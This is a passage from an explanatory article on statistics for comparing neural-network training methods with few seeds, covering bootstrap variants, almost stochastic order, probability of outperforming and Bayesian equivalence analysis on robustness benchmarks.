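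Their method, the stratified bootstrap, resamples runs separately within each game, so every resample has the original number of runs from each game, and then calculates the summary score. They prefer the interquartile mean as the summary. To calculate it, they rescale each game's scores so that random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1, pool the scores from all games and runs, discard the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest.

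They chose the interquartile mean because a few games with enormous scores can dominate an ordinary mean, while the median across games is noisy and would not change if nearly half the games scored zero. They found that reducing the uncertainty in the median to a reasonable size takes 50 to 100 runs per game. In one test, they compared an algorithm with an artificially improved copy of itself. The median needed about 25 runs to show a 25 per cent improvement and 100 runs to show a 10 per cent one, and the interquartile mean needed fewer.

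To check the intervals, Agarwal and colleagues trained one algorithm 200 times on every game. They drew 10,000 small sets of runs from these, calculated an interval from each set, and counted how often it contained the value from all 200 runs. For summaries over the 26 games, intervals from 5 to 10 runs per game contained that value close to 95 per cent of the time, while intervals from three runs were too narrow. For the mean score on a single game, they needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and on many games even intervals from 30 runs contained the value less than 95 per cent of the time. They therefore agree with Colas and colleagues about single tasks, and say that three to five runs is a small sample for bootstrapping a single task.

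Pooling helps because an average over 130 networks is close to normally distributed even if the scores on individual games are skewed. The estimate of its standard error also uses all 26 games, so 1.96 is nearly the right threshold. But pooling doesn't remove the factor of √((n − 1)/n), because the resampling within each game still draws from only a few runs. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* gives an extreme example, a British survey of welfare fraud with many groups of two people each. The bootstrap standard error was √(1/2) times the correct size, or 29 per cent too small, regardless of the number of groups.

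For a plain mean over many tasks, this factor alone would reduce the coverage of a 95 per cent interval to 89 per cent with three runs per task, 92 per cent with five and 94 per cent with ten, which fits what Agarwal and colleagues measured. They suggest that people with three runs might use a higher nominal coverage. Another option is to multiply the interval's width by √(n/(n − 1)), which widens it by 22 per cent for three runs.

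Few people seem to make either correction. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) uses the stratified bootstrap on Atari with 50,000 resamples but only three runs per game, and describes the result as statistically rigorous. With so few runs, the intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, and using many resamples doesn't correct this.

### Resampling runs and test items together

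So far the resampling has covered only training runs. Many papers instead train one network per method and resample the test items, which gives a valid interval for the difference between those two networks but ignores seed noise. A claim about how two training methods would perform on new images from the same source has to account for variation in both seeds and test images.

Sellam and colleagues designed the Multi-Bootstrap for this purpose. For each resample, it draws a set of seeds and, separately, a set of test examples, both with replacement, then averages the accuracy of the drawn networks on the drawn examples. It uses the same drawn examples for both training methods. If the methods also start from the same pre-trained checkpoints, it uses the same drawn seeds for both, which preserves any correlation between paired runs. Otherwise it draws seeds for each method independently. If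 there are several fine-tuning runs per checkpoint, it averages them first, because they aren't independent runs of the whole training procedure.

They applied it to a method for reducing gender bias in BERT, which trains the model on text with the gendered pronouns randomly swapped. They compared briefly training an existing model on this text with training a model on it from scratch, using 25 checkpoints for each. The bias score was the correlation between the model's pronoun choices for 60 occupations and the real proportion of women in them. It averaged 0.256 after the extra training and 0.192 after training from scratch. Resampling only the seeds gave p = 0.005, resampling only the occupations gave p = 0.053, and resampling both gave p = 0.132, so the evidence for a difference was much weaker when the test accounted for both sources of variation.

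These p-values are one-sided because each is the share of resamples in which the difference has the wrong sign. They are also too small when there are few runs. For the ten runs in the invented table, the same rule gives about 0.04, which many readers would accept as significant, while a one-sided Welch test gives 0.08. Sellam and colleagues prove that their method works when there are many seeds and many examples, and 25 checkpoints is much safer than five.

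Knopov and Shvai simulated what happens with fewer. Their simulated networks distinguished familiar images from unfamiliar ones, and each network's score was the probability that it rated a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one. All networks were tested on the same 2,000 familiar and 2,000 unfamiliar images, and the two methods were equally good. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95 per cent intervals, with each figure based on 1,000 simulated experiments.

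| Standard deviation from seeds | What is resampled | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | images only | about 53%, for any number of runs |
| 0.01 | runs and images | 83.5% with 2 runs, 94–95% by 5 to 8 runs |
| 0.005 | runs and images | 96–99% |
| 0.002 | runs and images | 98–100% |

Resampling only the images fails no matter how many runs there are. Averaging over more runs reduces the error from seed noise, but it narrows the interval at the same rate, so the interval misses the true value just as often.

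Resampling both runs and images can also make the interval too wide. Some noise is specific to one network on one image, and the procedure counts that noise up to three times, in the draw of runs, in the draw of images and in their combination. This explains the coverage of nearly 100 per cent when seed noise is small. It may also be why Sellam and colleagues' combined p-value of 0.132 is higher than the roughly 0.09 that their two separate results suggest.

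The recovery to 94 or 95 per cent by five to eight runs therefore seems to depend partly on two errors cancelling. Resampling a few runs makes the interval too narrow, and counting some of the image noise repeatedly makes it wider. When Knopov and Shvai made the networks agree more closely about individual images, there was less image noise to count, and coverage with large seed noise fell to 72.5 per cent with two runs and 89.7 per cent with five. The five-run figure is close to the 88 per cent that the earlier calculation gives for resampling five runs alone.

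Robustness scores are often closer to this less favourable case. On large shifted test sets such as ImageNet-Sketch, Jordan found real differences between networks that extra images would not average out. Across McCoy and colleagues' hundred BERT networks, scores on one category of sentence pairs varied greatly with the seed. With five runs on such a benchmark, it is safer to expect a nominal 95 per cent interval to have about 90 per cent coverage.

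### Studentised and corrected versions

The studentised bootstrap tries to account for uncertainty in the standard error. For each resample, it subtracts the observed difference from the resampled one and divides the result by that resample's standard error to get a t statistic. It then uses the percentiles of these t statistics in place of ±1.96. According to *Studentized Cheap Bootstrap* (2026), this reduces the coverage error of a one-sided interval from order 1/√n to order 1/n.

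That result is about how quickly the error shrinks as n grows, so it is weak evidence that the method works with three runs. One in nine resamples of three scores repeats a single score, giving a standard deviation of zero. In about 1 per cent of resamples this happens for both training methods at once, and the t statistic is undefined. With two runs per training method, it happens in a quarter of resamples. This bootstrap method also takes more computing for summaries that have no simple formula for the standard error, such as the interquartile mean, because each resample needs its own round of resampling.

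Another version, the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap, adjusts the interval's endpoints for bias and skewness. It does well when researchers resample test cases. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) compared its coverage with the percentile bootstrap's for nine segmentation scores and two classification scores at nine sample sizes, and BCa was significantly better every time. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that BCa's coverage for a classifier's accuracy was reliable when there were more than 50 test items and the accuracy was below 90 per cent. A simpler correction, adding one imaginary correct and one imaginary wrong answer to the data, gave acceptable coverage at every sample size.

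Neither correction works well for training runs. Adding imaginary answers only makes sense when each observation is a right or wrong answer. BCa adjusts for skewness, which you can't estimate reliably from a handful of runs, and it doesn't address the two causes of narrow intervals. When Agarwal and colleagues tried it with few runs, it did worse than the plain percentile method.

For a difference between two means, both errors can be corrected directly. Multiplying the standard error by √(n/(n − 1)) widens the running example's interval to −0.5 to 4.5 points. Then replacing the critical value 1.96 with 2.33 widens it further to −1.0 to 5.0 points, which is Welch's interval.

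### Several shifts and a few runs

A typical robustness benchmark has several shifted test sets, and researchers usually train one network per run and test it on all of them. In Atari, by contrast, they usually train a separate network for each game. Five runs and four shifts therefore give 20 scores per method but only five networks. A stratified bootstrap that resamples each shift separately would treat a network's four scores as if they came from four unrelated networks.

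The error depends on how strongly the scores are correlated. If scores on M shifts have equal variance across runs and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is 1 + (M − 1)r times what separate resampling assumes. With four shifts and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.5, and the interval should be about 1.6 times as wide. The correlations Jordan measured between shifted versions of ImageNet were mostly close to zero, so the error may be small there, but five runs are too few to check whether the correlations are also low on a new benchmark.

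It is simpler to average each network's scores over the shifts, which gives one number per run, and apply Welch's test to these averages. Knopov and Shvai do this when comparing two training methods on five sets of unfamiliar images, with two runs per method. The new method was ahead by 0.0056. Resampling both runs and images gave a 95 per cent bootstrap interval of −0.005 to 0.016. Welch's interval was wider, at −0.032 to 0.043, even though its confidence level was only 90 per cent. They recommend Welch's interval for three or fewer runs, and the false positive rates calculated above are a reason to prefer it for at least up to ten.

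The same approach works for any summary calculated separately for each network, such as its score on its worst shift. The bootstrap is more useful for summaries that pool several networks, such as a median or an interquartile mean. In that case, each resample should draw whole networks with all their scores, ideally from a set of 20 or more runs.

Some benchmarks do train a separate network for each shift, for instance by leaving out one kind of image at a time and testing on it. The stratified bootstrap suits these better. But with four kinds of image and three runs each, the coverage of a nominal 95 per cent interval for the mean would still be only about 87 per cent. Here too a t interval is easy to calculate. If s₁ₘ and s₂ₘ are the two methods' standard deviations on shift m, with n runs each, the standard error of the average gain over M shifts is

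(1/M) √(Σₘ (s₁ₘ² + s₂ₘ²)/n).

With equal spreads, the interval has 2M(n − 1) degrees of freedom, or 16 in this case, so the threshold is 2.12.

The interquartile mean is a poor choice for most robustness benchmarks. If a method scores about 80, 65, 50 and 30 per cent on four shifts, and its runs differ by only a point or two, discarding the top and bottom quarters of the pooled scores removes the easiest and hardest shifts. A new method that only raised the hardest score from 30 to 40 per cent would have the same interquartile mean.

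An ordinary average includes every shift but can hide opposite effects. In Knopov and Shvai's comparison, the new method was ahead by 0.028 on one set of images and behind by 0.012 on another, and an interval for the average difference doesn't apply to either set alone.

All these intervals also assume a fixed set of shifts. A researcher can resample the shifts as well as the runs to estimate how a method would do on other shifts of the same kind. Agarwal and colleagues did this with 55 Atari games in place of shifts, and the intervals became much wider because algorithms' scores varied so much between games. With four shifts, the interval would be unreliable as well as wide, because resampling so few understates the variation between shifts, for the same reason that resampling four runs understates the variation between runs.

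## What if the mean is not the right thing to compare?

Someone who trains a network once and then relies on it may care more about bad runs than about the average. In the earlier example of rare training failures, the baseline stays close to 61 per cent and the new method scores 43 in one run out of ten. If the new method's other runs score 63.5 instead of 63, its mean is 61.45, slightly above the baseline's, but many people would still choose the baseline.

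Researchers use two main alternatives to comparing means. Almost stochastic order (ASO) compares two methods' scores at every quantile. The probability of outperforming is the chance that a random run of one method scores above a random run of the other. The two measures can disagree with each other and with the mean. In this example, ASO favours the baseline, while the new method has a 90 per cent probability of outperforming it. Neither measure makes up for having too few runs. Many papers apply ASO with five runs and a lenient threshold, which produces far more false positives than Welch's test.

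In *Deep Dominance*, Dror, Shlomov and Reichart (2019) compared networks that find names in text, trained either without dropout or with variational dropout. They measured performance with F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1.

| | Variational dropout | No dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,599 | 225 |
| Mean | 0.8850 | 0.8772 |
| Median | 0.8896 | 0.8799 |
| Standard deviation | 0.0392 | 0.0247 |
| Worst run | 0.0119 | 0.5547 |
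| Best run | 0.9098 | 0.8995 |

Variational dropout has the higher mean, median and best score, but ASO ranks no dropout higher because some variational dropout runs were very bad. Comparing the worst scores isn't quite fair, since one method had more than eleven times as many runs that could fail. The runs differed in settings as well as seeds, so poor settings may explain some of the failures.

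### Stochastic order

A method's quantile at t is the value that a fraction t of its runs score at or below. At t = 0.1 it describes a bad run, at 0.5 the median run, and at 0.9 a good run. If F⁻¹(t) and G⁻¹(t) are the quantiles of methods A and B, then A stochastically dominates B when F⁻¹(t) ≥ G⁻¹(t) for every t between 0 and 1. This means A's bad runs are at least as good as B's bad runs, and the same holds for their median and good runs.

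Anyone who prefers higher scores should prefer a method that dominates in this sense, whatever their attitude to risk. But nobody can usefully test for it. Del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán (2017), in *An optimal transportation approach for assessing almost stochastic order*, recall a result that no valid test at the 5 per cent level has more power than one that ignores the data and declares dominance at random 5 per cent of the time. However many runs a researcher has, B might still be better in some part of the tail that the sample hasn't reached.

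Some researchers use the Mann-Whitney test to check for stochastic dominance, but it tests the probability that one method outperforms the other. Dror and colleagues prove in an appendix that stochastic dominance makes this probability greater than one half, and note that the reverse does not always hold. A significant Mann-Whitney result is therefore not evidence that one method is better at every quantile.

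### The violation ratio

Del Barrio and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question with a measure of how badly two distributions violate the order. For the claim that A dominates B, the violation ratio is

ε(A, B) = ∫ᵥ (F⁻¹(t) − G⁻¹(t))² dt / ∫₀¹ (F⁻¹(t) − G⁻¹(t))² dt,

where V is the set of quantiles at which A scores lower than B. The denominator is the square of the Wasserstein distance, which is the root-mean-square gap between the two distributions when the worst runs are matched with the worst and the best with the best. The ratio is the share of this squared gap that counts against A. It is 0 if A dominates B and 1 if B dominates A, and swapping the methods turns ε into 1 − ε.

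In the example with failed runs, the new method is 2.5 points ahead at 90% of the quantiles and 18 points behind at the rest. The weighted squared gaps are 0.9 × 2.5² = 5.6 where it leads and 0.1 × 18² = 32.4 where it trails. The violation ratio is therefore 32.4/38.0 = 0.85 for the new method over the baseline and 0.15 for the baseline over the new method. The baseline almost dominates despite its lower mean because squaring gives large gaps more weight.

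The methods can also differ in their ordinary variability. Suppose the first has normally distributed scores with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a mean of 58 and a standard deviation of 4. If z is the standard normal quantile at t, the first method leads by 2 − 3z points, so it is ahead when z is below 2/3, or in the lowest 75 per cent of runs. At the tenth percentile it leads by 58.7 to 52.9, but at the ninetieth it trails by 61.3 to 63.1. The mean squared gap is 2² + 3² = 13, of which 1.37 comes from the quantiles where the first method is behind, so the ratio is 0.105. The first method almost dominates, although the second has better top runs.

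The ratio does not measure the size of a gain. If two normal distributions have the same standard deviation, the gap between them is the same at every quantile, so any positive difference in means gives a ratio of 0, the best possible value, whether the gain is 0.01 points or 10. When the standard deviations differ, the ratio depends only on the difference in means divided by the difference in standard deviations. Means of 60.00 and 59.98 with standard deviations of 1.00 and 1.03 therefore also give 0.105, although the difference between those methods would matter to almost nobody.

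For normally distributed scores, the ASO ratio is below 0.5 exactly when the first method has the higher mean. Using 0.5 as the threshold for calling a method better therefore addresses the same question as a test of means. ASO addresses a different question only if the threshold is stricter or the scores aren't normal.

### From the observed ratio to a test

A researcher can calculate the ratio from observed scores, but needs to allow for sampling error. Dror and colleagues adapted a test by del Barrio and colleagues to neural networks, and Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2022), in *Deep-Significance*, published a software package for it. The test works like this:

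1. Calculate the violation ratio from the observed runs.
2. Resample each method's runs with replacement, as in the bootstrap, and recalculate the ratio. Repeat this many times.
3. Add 1.645 times the standard deviation of the resampled ratios to the observed ratio. The result, called ε_min, is meant to be an upper limit on the true ratio with 95 per cent confidence.
4. Declare A better than B if ε_min is below a threshold τ chosen in advance.

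The published formula looks more complicated because it multiplies and then divides by the same factor, which depends on the numbers of runs. The name ε_min is also confusing, since it is an upper limit on the violation. It is the smallest threshold at which the test would favour A.

In the running example, the sorted baseline scores are 58.7, 60.1, 60.8, 62.4 and 63.0, and the new method's are 60.3, 61.5, 62.9, 64.1 and 66.2. Each of the new method's scores is higher than the baseline score of the same rank, so the observed violation ratio is 0, the best possible value. Welch's test gave p ≈ 0.16 for the same scores.

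A ratio of 0 is weak evidence with so few runs. If two methods are identical and each has n runs, the chance that every sorted score of the first exceeds its counterpart is 1/(n + 1), which is one in four with three runs, one in six with five and one in eleven with ten. The observed ratio does not reflect this uncertainty, so the resampling has to account for all of it.

Resampling the ten scores gives ratios with a standard deviation of roughly 0.14, which makes ε_min about 0.23. The new method counts as better at a threshold of 0.5 but narrowly misses at 0.2. This limit is unreliable because the bootstrap understates uncertainty in small samples. Adding 1.645 standard deviations also assumes that the resampled ratios are roughly normal, but here most are close to 0 and a few are close to 1.

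The resampling fails if the two sets of scores don't overlap. Every resampled ratio is then 0, so their standard deviation is 0 and so is ε_min. If the two methods are identical, this happens in favour of a given method 5 per cent of the time with three runs each, and 17 per cent of the time with two. No threshold can bring the false positive rate below these figures.

The theory behind the ASO test assumes large samples. Del Barrio and colleagues simulated samples as small as 100 observations from each distribution. At that size, when one standard deviation was twice the other and the true ratio was exactly at the threshold, the test wrongly declared almost stochastic dominance 14 to 18 per cent of the time, depending on the threshold, instead of 5. With thousands of observations, the rate was mostly between 7 and 12 per cent. Their theory also excludes identical distributions, for which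 the ratio is 0/0, so only simulations can show how often the test gives a false alarm when two methods are the same.

### False alarms and missed gains

Ulmer and colleagues ran such simulations with 5 to 20 runs per method. The table shows their results for normally distributed scores. They measured power for a true gain of one-third of a standard deviation. The t-test is one-sided, like ASO, and uses a significance level of 5 per cent.

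| Runs per method | False positives, ASO at 0.2 | False positives, ASO at 0.5 | False positives, t-test | Power, ASO at 0.2 | Power, ASO at 0.5 | Power, t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.0% | 21.6% | 4.8% | 13% | 35% | 12% |
| 10 | 3.8% | 20.4% | 5.5% | 13% | 40% | 16% |
| 15 | 4.2% | 19.0% | 5.9% | 16% | 51% | 23% |
| 20 | 2.8% | 17.0% | 4.6% | 15% | 56% | 27% |

They recommend a threshold of 0.2 as an acceptable balance between false positives and missed gains. At that threshold, they found that ASO produced no more false positives than other tests but missed more real differences. They consider this a good trade for research, and they like that ASO's false positive rate keeps falling as runs are added, while the rates of other tests stay near 5 per cent.

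ASO gives fewer false positives than the t-test only with 10 or more runs. At five runs, ASO with a threshold of 0.2 had a false positive rate of 6.0 per cent for normal scores, 7.6 per cent for a skewed distribution and 8.8 per cent for a symmetric one with heavy tails. The t-test's rate stayed between 4.8 and 5.4 per cent. For a gain this small, the two tests had similar power at five runs, but by 20 runs the t-test's power had more than doubled while ASO's had barely changed.

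The simulations in which ASO looks best are probably misleading. They drew each method's scores from a mixture of two normal distributions, and ASO's false positive rates were between 0 and 0.4 per cent at the 0.2 threshold. But the t-test and the Mann-Whitney test also had rates of about 1 per cent or less, while two tests that pair the scores, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test and a permutation test, mostly stayed near 5 per cent. This suggests that the two methods' simulated scores were correlated, which makes any unpaired test look cautious.

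Dror and colleagues checked the error rates differently, by adding a little random noise to each of 255 sets of real scores and comparing the noisy set with the original. In these comparisons, 95 per cent of the ε values were between 0.396 and 0.631, so a threshold of 0.4 would give few false positives. But each noisy score was a slightly altered copy of an original one, whereas two methods' training runs are independent. Dror and colleagues also split each set of scores randomly in half 100 times and found that ε averaged 0.5, but that average could occur even with many false alarms in both directions. Neither check therefore justifies the test for five fresh runs per method.

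### How papers use ASO

Dror and colleagues use 0.5 as the threshold, and several later papers follow them. *Kompetencer* (2022), on classifying skills in Danish job adverts, compares models with five seeds each and treats any value below 0.5 as almost stochastic dominance. *DynDepNet* (2022), on brain scans, states the same rule. *NeuralSolver* (2024) also uses 0.5, but says that a method with a value below it could be considered superior "although with less confidence".

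In Ulmer and colleagues' simulations, this threshold had a false positive rate of 21.6 per cent in one direction at five runs. A researcher who tests both directions and reports whichever method wins would name a winner in about 43 per cent of comparisons between identical methods. *Kompetencer* corrects for the number of comparisons, which should reduce the rate, but the correction has no effect when the two sets of scores don't overlap.

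Dror and colleagues present it as a strength that ASO gave a winner in all 510 comparisons between language-processing models. Requiring a higher mean and a lower standard deviation gave a winner in 49 per cent of comparisons, and the Mann-Whitney test did so in 1 per cent. But a test that always gives a winner would also give one for two identical methods. In the 51 per cent of comparisons where neither of the other approaches gave a winner, ε averaged 0.202, so a threshold of 0.2 would probably have left many of them without a winner under ASO too.

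They also state that the values of ε_min for A over B and for B over A add up to 1, which is wrong by their own formula. Both values are upper limits, so before any cap at 1 they add up to 1 plus 3.29 times the standard deviation of the resampled ratios. Both can be above 0.5, in which case the test has found no winner.

This mistake leads people to misread high values. *Kompetencer* and *DynDepNet* both state that ε_min = 1 means B dominates A, but it may only mean that the runs are too few or too variable to rule anything out. In Ulmer and colleagues' demonstration, a pair of reinforcement-learning settings has a value of 1.0 in both directions, which can't mean that each dominates the other. *A multimodal LLM for the non-invasive decoding of spoken text* (2024) reports, from ten seeds per model, that its proposed model dominates the alternatives "with ε_min = 1". Supporting that claim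 requires a low value with the proposed model entered first.

*On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), a thesis that repeats the simulations, extends ASO to language models that are too expensive to retrain. It compares three existing models by varying the prompt, the worked examples in the prompt or the settings for generating answers, and treats the resulting accuracies as if they came from separate runs. The results apply to those three trained models and don't measure seed noise. One of the comparisons uses only three prompt templates, so the scores of two equally good models could easily separate by chance. The thesis acknowledges that parts of the procedure are guaranteed to work only with infinitely many scores.

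### The probability of outperforming

The probability of outperforming, P(A > B), is easier to explain than a violation ratio. In the running example, A won 19 of the 25 comparisons in the Mann-Whitney test, so the estimate is 0.76. The usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 0.16 and a 95 per cent interval from 0.44 to the maximum of 1, which includes 0.5.

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend this measure for comparing training methods. They calculate it from k pairs of runs as the share of pairs in which A wins, and pair the runs at random if the experiment has no natural pairs. Random pairing throws away information and makes the answer depend on which runs are paired. For the ten invented scores, different pairings give values from 0.4 to 1.0. When runs are unpaired, counting all 25 comparisons between A and B avoids the problem.

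Their test requires the lower end of a bootstrap interval for P(A > B) to be above 0.5, which they call statistical significance, and the upper end to be above a threshold γ, which they call statistical meaningfulness. They suggest γ = 0.75 because it separated noise from typical published improvements on their five tasks. For normal scores with equal spreads, this threshold corresponds to a gain of 0.95 standard deviations.

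The second condition is weak because it requires only that the data be compatible with a meaningful gain, and with a few runs the interval is almost always wide enough to meet it. Showing that the probability exceeds 0.75 would require the lower end of the interval to be above 0.75.

They calculate the number of runs per method with a formula that Noether published in 1987 for the Mann-Whitney test:

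N ≥ [(z₁₋α + z₁₋β) / (√6 (γ − ½))]².

With a 5 per cent false positive rate, 95 per cent power and γ = 0.75, Noether's formula gives 29 runs per method. At 80 per cent power it gives 17. Detecting smaller gains at 95 per cent power takes many more runs, 181 per method for γ = 0.6 and 722 for γ = 0.55. The formula assumes that the test compares every run of one method with every run of the other. If unpaired runs are instead matched at random, a similar calculation gives about 38 pairs rather than 29.

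With three to ten runs, the bootstrap interval has the same weakness as ASO's limit. If A wins all three pairs, it also wins all three in every resample, so the interval shrinks to the single value 1. If the two methods were identical, A would still win all three pairs one time in eight. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend this kind of interval only when the probability that A beats B is below 0.95.

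They simulated the test with 50 runs per method, using means and variances from their own experiments. The test gave false positives about 5 per cent of the time and missed about 30 per cent of the gains where P(A > B) was above 0.75. Comparing single runs gave false positives 10 per cent of the time and missed 75 per cent of those gains. Comparing averages gave false positives less than 5 per cent of the time but missed about 90 per cent of those gains.

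This result does not count against Welch's test, because the comparison of averages in their simulation required a fixed gap of about two standard deviations. They chose that gap to match the average published improvement. If scores are normally distributed, a true gap that large means P(A > B) = 0.92, so the rule was bound to miss most improvements with P(A > B) between 0.75 and 0.92, even with 50 runs. As they point out, a t-test adjusts its threshold to the variance and the number of runs.

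For comparisons across many tasks, Agarwal and colleagues use the average probability of improvement, which is the chance that a run of one algorithm beats a run of the other on the same task, averaged over the tasks. They recommend it as a supplement to the interquartile mean, because it shows how consistently an algorithm wins but not by how much. On a robustness benchmark with four shifts, a method that gained 0.1 points on three and lost 20 points on the fourth could still have an average probability of improvement well above one half.

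They also recommend plotting, for each possible score, the share of runs that exceed it. If one method's curve is never below the other's, its observed scores stochastically dominate the other's. Unlike a violation ratio, the plot shows where the two curves cross and by how much. Readers can also use it to find the share of runs that meet their own requirement.

With more than two methods, the probability of outperforming may not give a ranking, whereas means always do. Suppose method A always scores 63, B scores 62 in 60 per cent of runs and 65 in the rest, and C scores 61 in 40 per cent of runs and 64 in the rest. A then beats B with probability 0.60, B beats C with probability 0.64, and C beats A with probability 0.60, so no method is best by this measure.

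### Which measure suits a deployer?

The table compares the measures for the examples above. The first three rows use the true distributions and the last uses the observed scores.

| First method against second | Difference in means | Probability that the first outperforms | Violation ratio for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63.5 with occasional failures, against a steady 61 | +0.45 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
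| Mean 60 and standard deviation 1, against 58 and 4 | +2.0 | 0.69 | 0.105 |
| Mean 60.1 against 60.0, both with standard deviation 1 | +0.1 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Running example, new method against baseline | +2.0 | 0.76 | 0 (ε_min about 0.23) |

The mean is the right measure if every lost percentage point is equally bad for the deployer, even one who will train only one network. The probability of outperforming is better if only winning matters, as in a competition, or if the scores have no natural scale. It is a poor measure for safety decisions because it treats a loss of 18 points the same as a loss of a tenth of a point.

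ASO is closer to what a deployer needs when very bad runs are disproportionately harmful and hard to detect. Poor robustness can easily go unnoticed. Jordan found that accuracy on ordinary validation images barely predicts which networks do well on shifted ones, so a network that will score 43 on the shifted inputs may look normal before deployment. In Dror and colleagues' example, by contrast, anyone would notice an F1 score of 0.01 on the development set and train the network again. Someone who can discard such runs would probably do better with variational dropout, the method that ASO ranks lower.

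Even when bad runs matter most, a deployer can often replace ASO with a more direct measure, the share of runs that fall below the score they need. If they need 57 per cent in the example with means of 60 and 58, the first method falls short in about 0.1 per cent of runs and the second in 40 per cent. The deployer can read their risk from these figures, but not from a violation ratio of 0.105.

Like Welch's test, these measures don't account for failures that don't appear in the sample. If five runs of the new method in the opening example included no failure, the estimated probability of outperforming would be 1 and ε_min would be 0 in its favour, even though the baseline almost dominates in the long run. It takes 29 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

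## How can one tell whether a difference is too small to matter?

To show that two methods are about equally robust, a researcher has to decide how large a difference would matter and then show that the true difference is smaller. This takes many runs. With the spread in the running example, showing that two equally robust methods are within 1 point of each other would take about 71 runs per method. Researchers often skip these steps and treat a non-significant difference as evidence that two methods are equally robust.

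A non-significant result does not show that a difference is too small to matter, because studies with three to five runs per method miss most real differences. Training fewer runs makes it easier to conclude that a method that needs little compute is as robust as one that needs much more.

*Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) shows how rarely a non-significant result is good evidence that two methods are practically equivalent. It compared five classifiers in pairs on 54 data sets, and 341 of the 540 comparisons were not significant. A Bayesian analysis supported practical equivalence in only 74 of the 341, and 40 of those 74 came from a single pair, a decision-tree algorithm and a slightly extended version of it. For the other nine pairs, 34 of the 291 non-significant results (12 per cent) were good evidence of equivalence, and the rest were inconclusive.

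Lakens (2017) points out that being able to conclude that an effect is absent is just as important as being able to conclude that it is present. Bayesian estimation and equivalence tests both allow researchers to conclude that an effect is absent.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian statistics gives the unknown difference δ a probability distribution. The prior describes what a researcher believes about δ before seeing the scores, and the likelihood is the probability of the observed scores for each possible value of δ. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives the posterior, which describes what the researcher should believe afterwards:

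p(δ | scores) ∝ p(scores | δ) × p(δ).

The standard deviations across runs are also unknown, so they need priors too, and the calculation averages over their possible values.

Suppose the prior is flat, giving every value of δ equal weight, and the two methods have equal spreads. The posterior for the running example is then a Student t distribution centred on 2.0 points, with a scale of 1.29 and 8 degrees of freedom. The ordinary t-test uses the same numbers. (Giving each method its own spread makes the posterior slightly wider.) The probability that the new method is better by any amount is 92 per cent.

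That figure includes gains as small as a hundredth of a point. To exclude such gains, the researcher defines a region of practical equivalence, the range of differences too small to matter. With a region of ±1 point, the posterior probability is 77 per cent that the new method is better by more than a point, 21 per cent that the methods are practically equivalent, and 2 per cent that the new method is worse by more than a point.

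Benavoli and colleagues suggest declaring one of these three outcomes only if its probability exceeds 0.95. This threshold comes from assigning a loss of 20 to a wrong claim and a loss of 1 to making no claim. A claim with probability P then has an expected loss of 20(1 − P), which is below 1 only when P is above 0.95. At this threshold, the running example supports no claim. If the loss for a wrong claim were only four times the loss for no claim, the threshold would be 0.75, and the researcher could call the new method practically better.

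### How much the prior matters with five runs

Under a flat prior, a 30-point gain is as plausible as a half-point gain, which few people who have followed a robustness benchmark would believe. A sceptic might use a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, assuming that about two-thirds of new methods change the score by less than a point. The table shows the posterior for the same ten scores under three priors.

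| Prior for the difference | Better by more than 1 point | Within 1 point | Worse by more than 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 77% | 21% | 2% |
| Normal, standard deviation 2 points | 63% | 34% | 3% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 point | 37% | 61% | 2% |

The most probable outcome changes from "better" to "equivalent" even though the data are the same. The sceptic's 61 per cent probability of equivalence is hardly evidence for it, because the sceptic began at 68 per cent. The ten runs raised the sceptic's probability of a worthwhile gain from 16 to 37 per cent and nearly ruled out a worthwhile loss.

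The choice of prior matters less as the number of runs grows. If 50 runs per method had produced the same means and standard deviations, the probability of a gain above 1 point would be about 99 per cent with the flat prior and 97 per cent with the sceptical one. When Benavoli and colleagues compared two classifiers across 54 data sets, the probability that one was practically better stayed between 0.89 and 0.90 even with extreme priors. With only five runs, the prior can still change the result, so an author should show the results for at least two reasonable priors.

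### Outliers and failed runs

Kruschke (2013), in *Bayesian estimation supersedes the t test*, introduced a version of this analysis that handles outliers by modelling each group's scores with a Student t distribution instead of a normal one. The five unknowns are a centre and a spread for each group and a shared parameter ν, which controls how heavy the tails are. The distribution is nearly normal when ν is large. Lowering ν makes extreme scores more probable under the model, so they pull the estimated centre less.

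Kruschke's decision rule uses the 95 per cent highest density interval, the range that holds the most credible 95 per cent of the posterior. The researcher accepts that the methods are equivalent if the whole interval lies inside the region of practical equivalence, concludes that they differ if it lies wholly outside, and withholds judgement if it overlaps an edge. With a flat prior and normal scores, the interval for the running example is −1.0 to 5.0 points, almost the same as Welch's, so the researcher withholds judgement.

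The robust model can give too little weight to failed training runs. Suppose four runs score about 63 and one fails and scores 43. Their mean is 59, but the model can treat the failure as an outlier and estimate a centre much closer to 63. That would be sensible if the 43 were a recording error. If training really does fail in some runs, the model discounts the runs that a cautious deployer worries about. Five scores also contain very little information about ν, so the prior largely determines how much the model discounts outliers.

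### How wide should the region be?

For accuracy, Benavoli and colleagues use ±1 percentage point, which they call reasonable for classification but give little argument for. *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets* (Wainer, 2016) offers some independent support for a similar figure, proposing 1.12 points of error rate as the threshold below which a difference is practically irrelevant. The three best algorithms in that study did not differ significantly, and Wainer also used a Bayesian analysis to show that the differences between them were probably too small to matter.

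However, the later paper *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (Wainer, 2022) criticises any fixed region. One extra point is probably unimportant for a classifier at 79 per cent but impressive at 98 per cent, where it halves the errors. The same problem affects robustness scores, which can be near 95 per cent on a mild corruption and near 30 per cent on a severe one, so a region suited to one may be wrong for the other.

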